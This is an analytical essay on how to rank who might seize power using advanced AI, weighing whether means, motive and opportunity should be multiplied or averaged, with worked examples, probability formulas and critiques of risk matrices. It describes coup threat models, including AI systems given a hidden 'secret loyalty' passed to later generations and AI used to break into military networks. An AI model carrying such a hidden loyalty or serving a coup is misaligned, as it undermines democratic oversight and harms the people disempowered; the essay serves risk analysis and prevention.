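# Ranking who might seize power with AI: do means, motive and opportunity multiply, or can one make up for another?

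## The three factors and why the way they are combined matters

AI-enabled power concentration is the gathering of political, economic or military control into very few hands using advanced AI. Power is already unequal, but even dictators depend on soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run ministries and workers whose output pays for both. Researchers worry that AI could do all of that work and so end this dependence. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several routes, which can reinforce one another. A small group might use AI to seize control of an existing institution, such as a government. It might grow so rich from AI that governments can no longer control it. Or it might shape what everyone else reads and hears until most people cannot see what is happening, let alone organise against it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*,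 by Stead and Hobbs, uses "extreme" more narrowly, for cases in which a few actors severely disempower a majority of people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result.

Seizing a government is the clearest of these cases, and the one where it makes most sense to ask who would do it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. They assume AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, well beyond what existed when they wrote. They judge that, given such systems, the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen even in an established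 democracy.

They trace the danger to three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems replace soldiers and civil servants and obey a single person. A general who wants to overthrow a government today has to persuade other officers to join, but a commander of obedient robots would not. The second is secret loyalty. A chief executive could tell an AI workforce to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to the generation after that, until a later system with the same allegiance was running military equipment. The third is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or find weak points in a constitution. The force required may be small, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not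 intervene.

All of this concerns what someone could do or get away with. Whether anyone would want to is a separate question, one of what criminal investigators have long called motive.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Detectives, and especially detective novelists, ask whether a suspect had the means, the motive and the opportunity to commit the crime. According to Darling Axe's *The Detective’s Trinity*, the triad began as courtroom shorthand for explaining circumstantial evidence to a jury, though the essay is meant for fiction writers and is not a strong source on legal history. The three terms apply fairly easily to power-seeking. Means are the capabilities an actor controls and could use to take power, such as money, armed force or exclusive access to advanced AI. Opportunity is a situation in which the actor could attempt to take power and nobody would stop it. Motive is the probability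 that the actor would choose to take power, or the degree to which it would, whatever the reason.

That last definition departs from legal usage. In criminal law, intent is the guilty state of mind that a prosecutor has to prove, while motive is the reason behind it, such as greed or jealousy. A court can convict without knowing the motive. In 1979 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on the case of a man who admitted mailing a parcel bomb but said someone had tricked him into it. The court held that motive is never an essential element of an offence, though it can be evidence of intent.

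Anyone ranking possible power-seekers needs a meaning of motive closer to what lawyers call intent. People lose their say in government whether the new ruler wanted glory, feared a rival or sincerely believed he was saving the country, so motive here covers all of those reasons. It also covers the willingness to act, so someone who longs for power but recoils from what taking it would involve scores low.

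The score also depends on the act being considered. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson thought it quite likely that the heads of AI companies will use their systems to increase their own influence somewhat. He thought it not particularly likely that one of them will do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty in an AI system. The same executive could therefore score high on motive for gaining a little influence and low for planting a secret loyalty.

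Detective work is a poor guide to how much motive matters in forecasting coups. David Simon, who spent a year with homicide detectives in Baltimore, found that motive was interesting but rarely useful to them, as Darling Axe retells it. A suspect who could not explain away the means and the opportunity was a quicker route to a confession. But detectives investigate a killing that has already happened, so they know someone was willing to kill and only have to find out who. In forecasting coups, it may be that everybody who could seize power would choose not to, so the forecast has to take motive into account.

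Detectives can also treat means, motive and opportunity as a checklist, marking each one yes or no. Ranking who might seize power requires judging how much of each factor an actor has, and then choosing a rule for combining those judgments.

### The same scores in two different orders

Two invented actors show how much the ranking depends on the rule for combining the factors. Neither represents a real person, and their scores, from 0 to 1, are illustrative. Actor A has enormous means, little motive and a modest opportunity. Actor B has moderate means, a stronger motive and a slightly better opportunity.

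| | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.433 |
| Actor B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.060 | 0.400 |

Both columns use the same three scores for each actor. The product rule multiplies them and gives B more than twice A's result, while a simple average puts A slightly ahead.

The ranking reverses because the rules treat A's low motive differently. Averaging is the simplest example of a compensatory rule, one that lets a high score on one factor offset a low score on another, and A's 0.9 for means more than offsets the 0.1 for motive. A's means and opportunity alone add up to 1.2, which equals B's total across all three factors, so A would tie with B even with a motive of zero. Averaging therefore rates a person certain never to make an attempt as just as worrying as B.

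Multiplying lets one low score pull the whole result towards zero. That avoids the absurdity but makes the ranking depend heavily on motive, the score that is hardest to know. If A's motive were 0.23 instead of 0.1, A would overtake B under the product rule as well. That is a difference of only 0.13, and it is hard to imagine anyone claiming to measure someone else's willingness to overthrow a government that precisely.

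With motive left out, A leads whether means and opportunity are multiplied (0.27 against 0.20) or averaged (0.60 against 0.45). Forethought's list of likely coup-stagers also relies less on anybody's wish to rule than on what advanced AI could do, who might keep it to themselves and whose orders it might obey. That is a reasonable choice for a report about prevention, but it means that "most likely" is based on who would be best placed if they tried. The list ranks people by means and opportunity, and it would rank them on all three factors only if AI executives, presidents and generals were about equally willing to seize power. They may be, but that needs a separate argument.

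### "No motive, no threat" against "enough means makes motive a detail"

People who would favour the product rule start from the fact that a coup is something a person decides to do, so owning a data centre does not make someone a threat if they have no wish to seize power. If motive, means and opportunity are each necessary, the absence of any one of them is enough to prevent a coup. This is the basis of the formal case for multiplying them.

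Davidson reasons roughly this way when he estimates the risk. Asked on AXRP how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, he said 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thought some conditions fairly likely, among them that very few companies would develop superintelligent systems and that there would be few effective checks on their chief executives. He put a couple of other steps at no more than 50%, such as whether a key executive would ever decide on something egregious and whether the scheme would work technically, and suggested 40% for each of two. Two steps at 40% make 16%, so his 10% is a loose rounding. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company and a head of state offer separate routes whose chances add up. Within the company route, though, the executive's decision is still one of the steps multiplied together, so if it is sure not to happen,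 the chance of a coup by that route is zero.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly cautions that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, because a pathway to either would have to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The size of an actor's resources does not explain either of these.

The rival view is that motive matters little when someone has enough means. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made an argument of this kind about his own industry. In an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he placed AI companies just behind authoritarian governments as "the next tier of risk" because they control large data centres, train the leading models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. He said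 that such companies could use their products to brainwash the public, and his argument doesn't assume that any of them wants to.

One reason to take this view seriously is that people can acquire the means to seize power without planning to. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported Amodei's unease at an "overnight" and accidental concentration of power in the AI industry. Forethought makes the related point that heads of state and AI executives have immediate reasons to push for loyal AI systems, even if they don't intend to seize power later. By the time anyone forms that intention, the means may already be in place.

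Means can also change hands, as when a board replaces a chief executive or voters replace a president. According to *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, coup plotters would plausibly go after the organisation that holds the strongest AI by threatening its leaders, winning them over or planting people inside. The good character of the person now in charge is therefore only partly reassuring, because someone else's motive may end up directing the system.

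These are good arguments, but most of them are compatible with multiplying. They show that A's motive score should be higher or much less certain, or that it should apply to the office and whoever might come to control it rather than to its present holder. Someone could accept all of them, raise A's motive score from 0.1 to 0.3, multiply, and rank A above B, 0.081 to 0.060. The two camps really disagree only about cases in which motive is known to be close to zero and means are overwhelming, where the product is almost zero but the average is still substantial. Defending the average in such cases requires arguing that a sufficiently strong position lets even a faint wish succeed, which is the central argument for compensation.

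### Whom to watch and whom to constrain

Regulators, legislative committees and security services have limited staff, and a ranking helps them decide how to use their staff's time. Suppose an oversight body divided its attention between A and B in proportion to their scores. Multiplying the factors would give A about 31% and B about 69%, while averaging them would give A 52% and B 48%. For a body with a few hundred investigators working over several years, the choice of method would determine whether A was a side concern or, narrowly, the main one.

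The rule for combining the factors also affects what investigators look for. If a weak motive is enough to rank an actor low, whatever its means and opportunity, they will want evidence of motive, such as how the actor has behaved when laws or colleagues stood in the way, what instructions engineers or officers have received, and whom the actor has promoted and dismissed. Such evidence is scarce, and an actor with something to hide has a strong reason to supply misleading evidence. If great means count heavily by themselves, investigators can look at things that are easier to check, such as who has access to the strongest models, who can change their training, and how many military systems answer to one person.

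A body that trusts a low motive score may leave the best-equipped actor in the country unsupervised because of a guess about character. But if it considers only means, it will direct much of its effort at people who would never have tried to seize power, and it may miss a less conspicuous actor, like B, who would.

Limiting the power of an office is easier to justify than treating its holder as a suspect, because it doesn't require accusing anyone. Forethought, for example, recommends that governments adopt a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The rule applies to every commander, so a government could adopt it without having to judge whether a particular commander is scrupulous or ambitious.

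## Defining the event, the actor and the scale before scoring

Actors A and B came with scores already assigned. Someone scoring a real executive or general first has to decide what event the scores concern, who counts as the actor and what the numbers mean. The answer to any one of these questions can move A above B, so people who think they disagree about multiplying may only have answered them differently.

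### A seizure of power, or a concentration that nobody planned

If the event being scored is a coup, motive is a necessary condition, because a coup requires somebody to decide to attempt one. Choosing this event therefore means accepting that a near-zero motive brings the whole score close to zero.

The event could instead be defined as power ending up in very few hands by any route. Stead and Hobbs say extreme concentration occurs when AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power in a way that disempowers a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched. They define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even against resistance, an idea they borrow from the sociologist Max Weber.

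This definition doesn't mention a plan to rule. Some of the routes that Stead and Hobbs list do need one, such as hacking AI systems or giving them a hidden loyalty. But a company could also build up its lead gradually through ordinary competition. Stead and Hobbs count the displacement of labour income among the ways people could lose economic power, and an employer who replaces staff with software may only want to cut the wage bill. Entrenchment can also happen without a plan, if a society comes to depend on AI systems because the alternatives have disappeared.

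80,000 Hours argues that governments now have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more productively and pay more tax. That reason would weaken if AI companies supplied nearly all of a government's revenue, even if nobody intended that. 80,000 Hours also worries that AI advisers might favour the companies that built them, either because the companies trained them to or because nobody considered how the training might skew their advice. The public could be equally misled in both cases, though only the first involves a motive.

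Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, described an outcome of this mixed kind in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She imagined a United States that still holds elections, but where small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Voters no longer have jobs and pick whoever offers the most generous state handouts, while a few oligarchs set foreign policy and decide what to invest in. Qureshi said she was more worried by stories with a deliberate adversary. Hadshar agreed and thought we would probably end up in that world, but she was unsure how clean the distinction was, since it might make sense to treat some structural forces as adversaries too.

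The effect on the ranking is easy to write down. Let *m* be the probability that an actor tries to take power, *s* the probability that it ends up with power if it tries, and *u* the probability that it ends up with power if it does not try. The overall probability is then

*m* × *s* + (1 − *m*) × *u*.

For a coup, *u* is zero and the probability is *m* × *s*, so zero motive means zero risk. If the event includes unplanned concentration, *u* is above zero, and an actor with no motive still has a probability of *u*. Motive raises that probability, but by less as *u* gets closer to *s*.

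For A and B, take *s* to be means times opportunity, which gives 0.27 for A and 0.20 for B. Suppose that an unplanned route is half as likely to end in power as a planned one. A's total is then 0.149 and B's is 0.130, although B led by more than two to one when only deliberate seizures counted. A leads whenever an unplanned route is more than about 32% as likely to end in power as a planned one. Using the same percentage for both actors is a simplification, and it favors B if great means are what make it possible to gain power without a plan. "Opportunity" also needs a broader meaning here, because there is no attempt for anyone to stop. It has to mean something like the absence of people able to notice and correct what is happening.

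The plus sign in the formula joins two routes to power, but great means still cannot offset a weak motive within a planned attempt. Someone can therefore multiply along each route and still conclude that A is the bigger worry. I suspect the intuition that motive hardly matters given enough means comes largely from thinking of the broader event.

How large *u* is depends on how extreme the outcome has to be. 80,000 Hours thinks that one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world combined only through a concerted and well-coordinated effort, giving up gains from trade and keeping its technology from spreading. For the most extreme outcomes, then, even an economic route may need something close to intent.

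The size of the event also changes who looks dangerous. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to 80,000 Hours, so the means needed to seize one government can be small. But no single institution makes all the world's important decisions, and 80,000 Hours warns that someone who captured one government might still be far from making them all. An officer with a loyal battalion might rank above an AI lab leader for a coup but far below for global control.

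Mixed cases also need a rule. A company might become dominant for ordinary commercial reasons, then use its AI systems to block legislators who try to break it up. A workable test is to count a case as deliberate if the actor took at least one step in order to put its power beyond challenge. By that test, the company's case becomes deliberate when it blocks the legislators. The motive to score is its willingness to do that when its means are already large.

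### A person, an office or a class

"The AI lab leader" might mean a particular chief executive, the post of chief executive, or everyone who runs a leading AI company. Scoring a particular person means judging that person's character, while scoring the post means allowing for successors as well. A score for the whole group also depends on its size, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who tries to seize power.

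If each of *n* people has probability *q* of seizing power, each has probability 1 − *q* of not doing so. If they are independent, the probability that none of them does is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If A's product of 0.027 is treated as a probability, it is nine times that of a person with a probability of 0.003. Ten such people have a combined probability of 0.0296, slightly more than A's. An investigator who can follow only one person should still follow A, but a legislature drafting rules for a post that the ten hold has reason to look at all of them.

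The formula works only if *q* is a probability. B's average score was 0.400, and putting that into the formula for ten people like B gives a 99.4% chance of a seizure of power. This implausible result comes from treating an average of three judgements as a probability. Comparing a person with a class therefore requires scores that behave like probabilities.

Independence is a strong assumption too. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of seizing power, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But their chances may all depend on whether the country's safeguards hold. Suppose the safeguards have a 50% chance of failing, and each person has a 19% chance of success if they fail and a 1% chance if they hold. Each person's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 49%, because the successes are concentrated in the cases where safeguards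 fail. Members of a class such as AI executives or generals share laws, technology and crises, so a formula that assumes independence will often overstate the class's risk.

It can also understate it. 80,000 Hours warns that alarm about power concentration could set off a scramble, in which people who believe that everyone else is consolidating power try to seize it first. In that case each member's *q* rises as they come to believe that the others are consolidating power, so an estimate made in calm times will be too low.

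It is better to score a conspiracy as a single actor. If a colonel needs three other officers to join him, scoring all four separately would count one plot four times. If obedient military AI removed the need to recruit other officers, each officer would come closer to being a separate risk, and the formula would fit better than it does now.

### Numbers that are only labels

People often rate risks as low, medium or high, or from 1 to 5, and then multiply the ratings. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses S. S. Stevens's classification of scales to explain what is wrong with this. Weight and probability are on ratio scales, where one value can be twice another, so multiplying them makes sense. School grades and finishing places are on ordinal scales, which give only the order. Likewise, a 4 for motive is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high,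 because the numbers only stand for words such as "high" and "moderate".

A has high means, low motive and medium opportunity, while B is medium on all three. Every row below keeps these judgements and changes only the numbers that stand for low, medium and high, to show how much the choice of numbers matters.

| Numbers for low, medium and high | A's product | B's product | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
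| 1, 2, 3 for every factor | 6 | 8 | B |
| 1, 3, 9 for means; 1, 2, 3 for the others | 18 | 12 | A |
| 1, 3, 9 for every factor | 27 | 27 | Neither |
| 0, 1, 2 for every factor | 0 | 1 | B |

There is a case for each row. Someone might prefer 1, 3, 9 for means because they think the gap between the best AI systems and the next best is wider than any gap in ambition. But that is a claim about the world, and they should argue for it openly rather than leave it implicit in the labels.

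A and B tie in the third row because 1, 3 and 9 are successive powers of three, and multiplying powers of three adds their exponents. The products therefore rank actors exactly as adding scores of 1, 2 and 3 would, and A and B both add up to six. With ordinal scores, then, the choice between multiplying and adding can amount to a choice of which numbers label the levels. Car-safety engineers use the same arithmetic. Krisper describes a standard hazard analysis in which engineers rank severity, exposure and controllability on roughly logarithmic scales and then add the ranks, which is close to multiplying the underlying quantities.

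The bottom row needs a clear meaning for zero. Krisper objects to scales that include zero, because one zero cancels every other property, however extreme, and a real risk should never score nothing. For motive, I think that is half right. If zero means that the actor will certainly never try, a total of zero is correct for a coup. If zero only labels the lowest category, that category will include people with a small but real chance of trying, and they should not all drop out of the ranking. Starting at 1 has the opposite fault. On a five-point scale, an actor with top marks for means and opportunity and the lowest mark for motive scores 5 × 1 × 5 = 25, which beats an actor who scores 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The scores are still multiplied, but the lowest mark for motive does much less to rule an actor out.

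Multiplying scores can rank a smaller loss above a larger one. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his four-point scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6, while the plane scores 4 and 1, which multiply to 4. But the plane loses 200 litres a year and the car about 26 (Krisper gives the car's loss as 100, an arithmetic error, but the plane is worse either way).

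### The case against quick scoring, and what its defenders say

Risk managers usually set out such ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks and a higher rating to the smaller of two. Cox found that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, the grid can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

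Cox's result is about two factors and doesn't automatically extend to three, but its point about negative correlation should worry anyone scoring power-seekers. If screening works, the people with the greatest means will tend to have the weakest motive.

The consultant Douglas Hubbard makes harsher criticisms, which Eight to Late's blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) summarises. He argues that scoring methods ignore scorers' biases, and that people interpret "high" differently even with written guidance. In his analysis, 75% of responses on a five-point scale are a 3 or a 4, so a one-point change can greatly affect the result. The methods also tend to assume that factors are independent, which users rarely check. In a comment under the post, Hubbard wrote that many of these methods are as formal and structured as astrology. He and Evans returned to the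 subject in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010).

Julian Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices, saying they can be very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting complicated data. He grants that users who are inexperienced, biased or have an agenda can produce misleading ratings. He also calls the only consequence table in Cox's article a poor example. Cox advises caution and a careful explanation of the judgements built into the matrices, but does not tell people to abandon them.

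The same Eight to Late post contains a better defence of simple scoring, in its report of Hubbard's praise for work by Dawes. Dawes presented evidence that simple weighted sums can beat clinicians' intuition, even when the weights themselves come from intuition, because people are good at spotting which factors matter and bad at combining them. But those models earned their reputation because people checked their predictions against what happened. Pest-control agencies can check their scoring schemes in a similar way. Makowski and Mittinty (2010) note in *Comparison of Scoring Systems for Invasive Pests Using ROC Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulations* that these schemes may average, weight, add or multiply experts' scores, and that a useful scheme will separate harmful pests from harmless ones. Nobody has a list of past AI-enabled coups to check a scheme against, so this defence does not yet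 apply to scoring power-seekers.

Quick scoring saves less time than it seems to. For formulas that multiply several variables whose true range is zero to one, the environmental economics blog Pannell Discussions advises scoring each variable within that range instead of inventing a points system. This is no more difficult, and it makes the meaning of each variable clearer.

Even when written as numbers, A's scores are probabilities only if the 0.9 is the chance that its capabilities would be enough for the event in question, the 0.1 is the chance that it would choose to try, and the 0.3 is the chance that an opening comes up in the period, with each judged in light of the others. All three will still be guesses, but a guessed probability is a claim that someone can dispute, and unlike a box marked "low", it can have a range, such as 0.05 to 0.25.

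### A checklist to settle before scoring

- State the event so that two people looking back would agree on whether it had happened. Say whether an unplanned concentration counts, and whether the event covers one government or the world.
- Name the actor as a person, an office including its successors, or a class. For a class, say how many members it has and what might make their chances move together.
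- Fix the period. A 1% chance each year becomes about 9.6% over ten years if the years are independent, and an official whose term ends in the spring should not compete with a decade of someone else's tenure.
- Give each factor a probability or a range, and say what it is the probability of. If only low, medium and high are available, show the categories side by side and leave them unmultiplied.

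An entry that defines the event, the actor and the scale might read: "the probability that whoever heads this company between January 2027 and December 2031 unlawfully takes control of the national government and holds it for at least a month".

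## Multiplying the factors

Once an entry specifies the event, the actor and the period, its three scores can be probabilities, which can be combined using an exact rule from probability theory. Most people who multiply three scores use a simplified version of that rule. Most objections to multiplying are objections to the simplified version, since the exact rule is hard to dispute.

### The chain rule and the shortcut

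The probability that two events both happen is the probability of one times the probability of the other given that the first has happened. If it rains on 30% of days and the bus runs late on half of the rainy ones, then 15% of days have both rain and a late bus. This works even if the two are related, because the "half" counts only rainy days. A third event adds a third term, conditional on the other two, and so on for any number of events. This is called the chain rule of probability.

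Suppose that nobody can seize power without means, motive and opportunity, and that anyone who has all three will succeed. Then

P(seizure) = P(means) × P(motive, given means) × P(opportunity, given means and motive).

In 1,000 imagined versions of the next five years, Actor A has sufficient means in 900 and would choose to try in 10% of those, which leaves 90. An opening comes up in 30% of the 90, which leaves 27 out of 1,000, or A's 0.027.

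Attempts to seize power can also fail later, even if nobody stops them at first. On AXRP, Davidson mentioned a military coup in Ghana after which widespread dissatisfaction with the country's government led the soldiers to hand power back to a more democratic regime. A fourth term, the probability of success given the other three, allows for this. Leaving it out doesn't change a ranking if it is about the same for every actor, because it would shrink every total in the same proportion. It may well differ, though, because an actor whose AI could replace uncooperative workers and officials would have less to fear from such dissatisfaction than a colonel without such AI.

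The chain rule holds whether or not the factors influence one another, and its terms can come in any order. For example, an analyst could begin with motive and then estimate how likely someone with that motive is to acquire the means. The only substantive assumption is that every factor is necessary, which is true of a coup but not of an unplanned concentration of power.

The contested step is to replace the conditional probabilities with separate scores. The analyst judges means from a list of capabilities, motive from apparent character, and opportunity from the state of the institutions. Multiplying these scores is correct only if learning one would not change the analyst's estimate of the others.

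Actor B's motive score of 0.3 might be an average of 0.5 in the futures where B has the means and 0.1 in those where it does not. The chain rule uses the 0.5, so if B's opportunity stays at 0.4, its total is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10 instead of 0.06. The pattern could also be reversed, perhaps because screening keeps ambitious people away from the strongest systems, so that B's motive is 0.1 when it has the means and 0.5 when it does not. The average is still 0.3, but the total falls to 0.02 and B drops below A. The total therefore depends on whether great means tend to create motive, which is an empirical question.

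If it isn't known how the factors are related, their separate scores only limit the total to a range. The three factors can't occur together more often than the rarest one occurs, so A's total could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1 and B's anywhere from 0 to 0.3. Multiplying the scores gives a single value within each range by assuming that the factors are independent.

### Capability times intent

Defence analysts commonly say that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the saying to what appears to be its source, a 1958 article by J. David Singer, a scholar of international conflict. Singer wrote that threat perception equals estimated capability times estimated intent, so his formula concerned what one government believes about another, not the probability of an attack. It has no term for opportunity, which two nuclear-armed blocs could perhaps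 take for granted.

Singer was writing about what he called the armament-tension dilemma. Governments arm because they distrust one another, and each other's weapons deepen that distrust, so it is unclear whether to reduce the arms or the tensions first. If perceived threat is the product of capability and intent, it disappears when either falls to zero, so either approach would work. As Greenhough recounts, Singer concluded that states should hand their weapons to the United Nations instead of dismantling or repurposing them, which would have addressed capability.

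No such transfer took place. In Greenhough's account, the Cold War threat fell to zero because the other factor, intent, disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed. This is an example of a veto, in which one near-zero factor brings the whole score close to zero. The weakness is that Russia still had the warheads, so anyone who relied on the zero was relying on a judgement about intentions, which can change much faster than an arsenal.

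The same formula now appears in analysis of AI. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that works on catastrophic threats, defines threat as intent times capability, and risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Risk is therefore the product of four factors. Intent and capability correspond to motive and means. Vulnerability, which covers weaknesses in technical systems, institutions and oversight, is close to opportunity. Consequence, the harm that follows, has no counterpart among means, motive and opportunity, which concern how likely a seizure is, not how bad it would be. A ranking can leave consequence out if every entry concerns the same event, but not if it compares a coup in a small country with one in a nuclear power.

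FAS counts AI developers among the actors that can create threats, alongside states, militaries and criminal groups. It expects AI mainly to multiply capability by strengthening existing tools of coercion. AI could also make intent harder to judge, because when officials delegate decisions to a system, outsiders may have to infer the officials' aims from the system's actions.

FAS warns that its formula is a heuristic, not a literal equation, because threat, vulnerability and consequence do not behave independently. Attackers adapt, for example, and vulnerabilities shift in response to defences. FAS cites an article by Cox, the critic of risk matrices, on the formula's limits for analysing terrorism. The warning is sound, but the chain rule still holds when factors depend on one another. If a defender closes one weakness and the attacker turns to another, the analyst has to estimate the terms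 again under the new conditions, instead of keeping scores made once for each factor in isolation.

### Several ways to meet one condition

Political scientists Benjamin Most and Harvey Starr used a similar structure to explain why wars happen, based on opportunity and willingness. Their "opportunity" is broader than the term used here because it includes the capabilities that make an action possible, which this report calls means. Their "willingness" is close to motive. Management researchers use a three-part version, the ability, motivation and opportunity model of behaviour. *Chapter 2 Theory*, part of an online book on testing for necessary conditions, lists this model among the established theories that researchers have framed in terms of necessity.

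Cioffi-Revilla and Starr (1995) put the idea in terms of probability in *Opportunity, Willingness and Political Uncertainty*. They treated opportunity and willingness as both necessary for any political behaviour, and assumed that each can come about in several uncertain ways that can substitute for one another.

A formula follows from those premises. Suppose there are *j* ways for the opportunity to arise, each with probability *a*, and *k* possible sources of willingness, each with probability *b*. If the ways are independent, the chance that at least one of them works has the same form as the chance that at least one member of a class seizes power. Because the behaviour needs both conditions, the results for opportunity and willingness multiply:

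P = [1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*j*</sup>] × [1 − (1 − *b*)<sup>*k*</sup>].

If the ways are not equally likely to work, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failure. The table shows this calculation for all three of Actor B's factors, where B is imagined as a political executive and the probabilities are chosen to reproduce B's usual scores.

| Factor | One way to meet it | Another way | At least one |
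|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Controls enough military AI: 0.375 | Wins the help of an AI company: 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Motive | Fears prosecution after leaving office: 0.2 | Believes the country needs saving: 0.125 | 0.3 |
| Opportunity | A disputed election: 0.25 | A security crisis: 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the company refuses to help, B's means fall to 0.375 and its total falls from 0.06 to 0.045. B can make up the loss by raising its chance of controlling enough military AI to 0.5. Similarly, if investigators establish that B has no fear of prosecution, B still has its other reason to seize power, so its motive falls only to 0.125. Its total then falls from 0.06 to 0.025, just below A's.

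All of this substitution is within a single factor. Extra military AI can replace a company's help because both are means, but neither can replace a motive. Even if B were certain to have the means and the opportunity, its total could not exceed its 0.3 for motive. People who say that great resources make up for other shortcomings may be thinking of substitution within a factor, which the product rule allows.

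The "at least one" term also applies to repeated chances over time. Quincy Wright's *Study of War* uses the same expression for the probability of war in a period containing *n* crises, as Cioffi-Revilla and Dacey discuss in *The probability of war in the n-crises problem*. If each crisis has a 5% chance of escalating to war, twenty crises give a 64% chance of at least one war.

A new crisis gives a person a new opening but doesn't necessarily change their motive. Suppose A lives through five crises, each with a 0.3 chance of giving it an opening, and its motive stays the same. The chance of at least one opening is 0.83, so A's total is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.83, or about 0.075. Repeating the whole product of 0.027 five times would give 0.128, which is too high because it exceeds the 0.1 chance that A would ever try.

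### Longer chains favour stronger actors

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) use a longer chain than means, motive and opportunity to ask whether a biological attack is more likely to come from the many people with few resources or the few with a great deal of power. In their model, an actor must get through each of *N* steps between intent and a biological event.

*Who Should We Fear More* models the steps as independent and makes two further assumptions. An actor's chance of passing a step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, so it is low for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. Power itself follows a power law, meaning there are a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. The paper concludes that if an attack did happen, the perpetrator would probably still be highly powered. As the number of steps falls, however,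 weaker actors can quickly become the likelier source.

To see why, suppose that 10 powerful actors pass each step 90% of the time, 100,000 weak actors pass each step 30% of the time, and every actor tries once.

| Steps | Expected successes, powerful | Expected successes, weak | Powerful actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 243 | 2% |
| 8 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 40% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 86% |
| 12 | 2.8 | 0.05 | 98% |

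Each extra step removes a tenth of the powerful group's successes and seven tenths of the weak group's, so the ratio of powerful to weak successes triples. The 10 powerful actors have fewer successes than the 100,000 weak ones at eight steps and more at nine. In this model a single powerful actor is always more dangerous than a single weak one, and only the ranking of the two groups changes with the number of steps.

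Power helps at every step of a takeover, but multiplying scores for means, motive and opportunity counts it only once, under means. A coup plotter with great resources might use them to recruit allies, hide the plan, disable communications and hold the capital. A single score for means may therefore understate the advantage of the strong. But if AI took over several of those steps, fewer would depend on the plotter's own power, and the many less powerful people, such as mid-ranking officers, would matter more.

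Sandberg and Nelson found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is what mainly limits actors. Montague (2023) stressed this qualification, noting that one step much harder than the rest might overturn their conclusion about which actors pose the greatest threat. Montague summarizes that conclusion as saying that students and amateur biologists, as a class, make up most of the danger, though in the original this holds only when the chain is short. Montague is still right about the effect of a hard step, and the table's example can show it too. If the five-step chain gains a sixth step that powerful actors pass half the time and weak ones once in a thousand attempts, the powerful group's share rises from 2% to about 92%. Getting hold of the most capable AI systems might be such a step.

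### A 10% estimate, taken apart

Davidson's rough 10% estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States is the same sort of calculation, with fewer steps. He gave two uncertain steps 40% each, which multiply to 16%. To reach 10%, the conditions he called fairly likely would need a combined probability of about 62%. He didn't give that figure, but it is reasonable for several conditions that are each likely but not certain.

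The two uncertain steps do not match the three factors one to one. One step was whether a company executive would decide to do something egregious. Davidson thought the executive might not, because it might be a step too far (motive) or because the world might by then have introduced checks that made it hard to do (opportunity). The single 40% therefore covers both factors. Treating it as a score for motive and multiplying it by a separate score for opportunity would count the checks twice.

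He also had doubts about the other step, whether the scheme would work technically. He expects hundreds of specialised systems to control a military's different robots and drones, rather than one general-purpose model controlling them all. The plotters would need hidden control over all of these systems while they were being built, and military contractors might have people or less powerful AIs reviewing the designs. The plotters would also need to be confident that their own AI was not secretly misaligned, with goals of its own.

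He also wondered about adding the head-of-state route. If that route also had a 10% chance, the total would be 20%, which is exact only if the two routes can never both succeed. Treating them as independent gives 19%. If both depend on the same background conditions, which have a 62% chance of holding, and each route then has a 16% chance of succeeding, the total is about 18%. The differences between these totals are small compared with the uncertainty in the made-up 10%, and nearly all of the increase comes from counting a second route.

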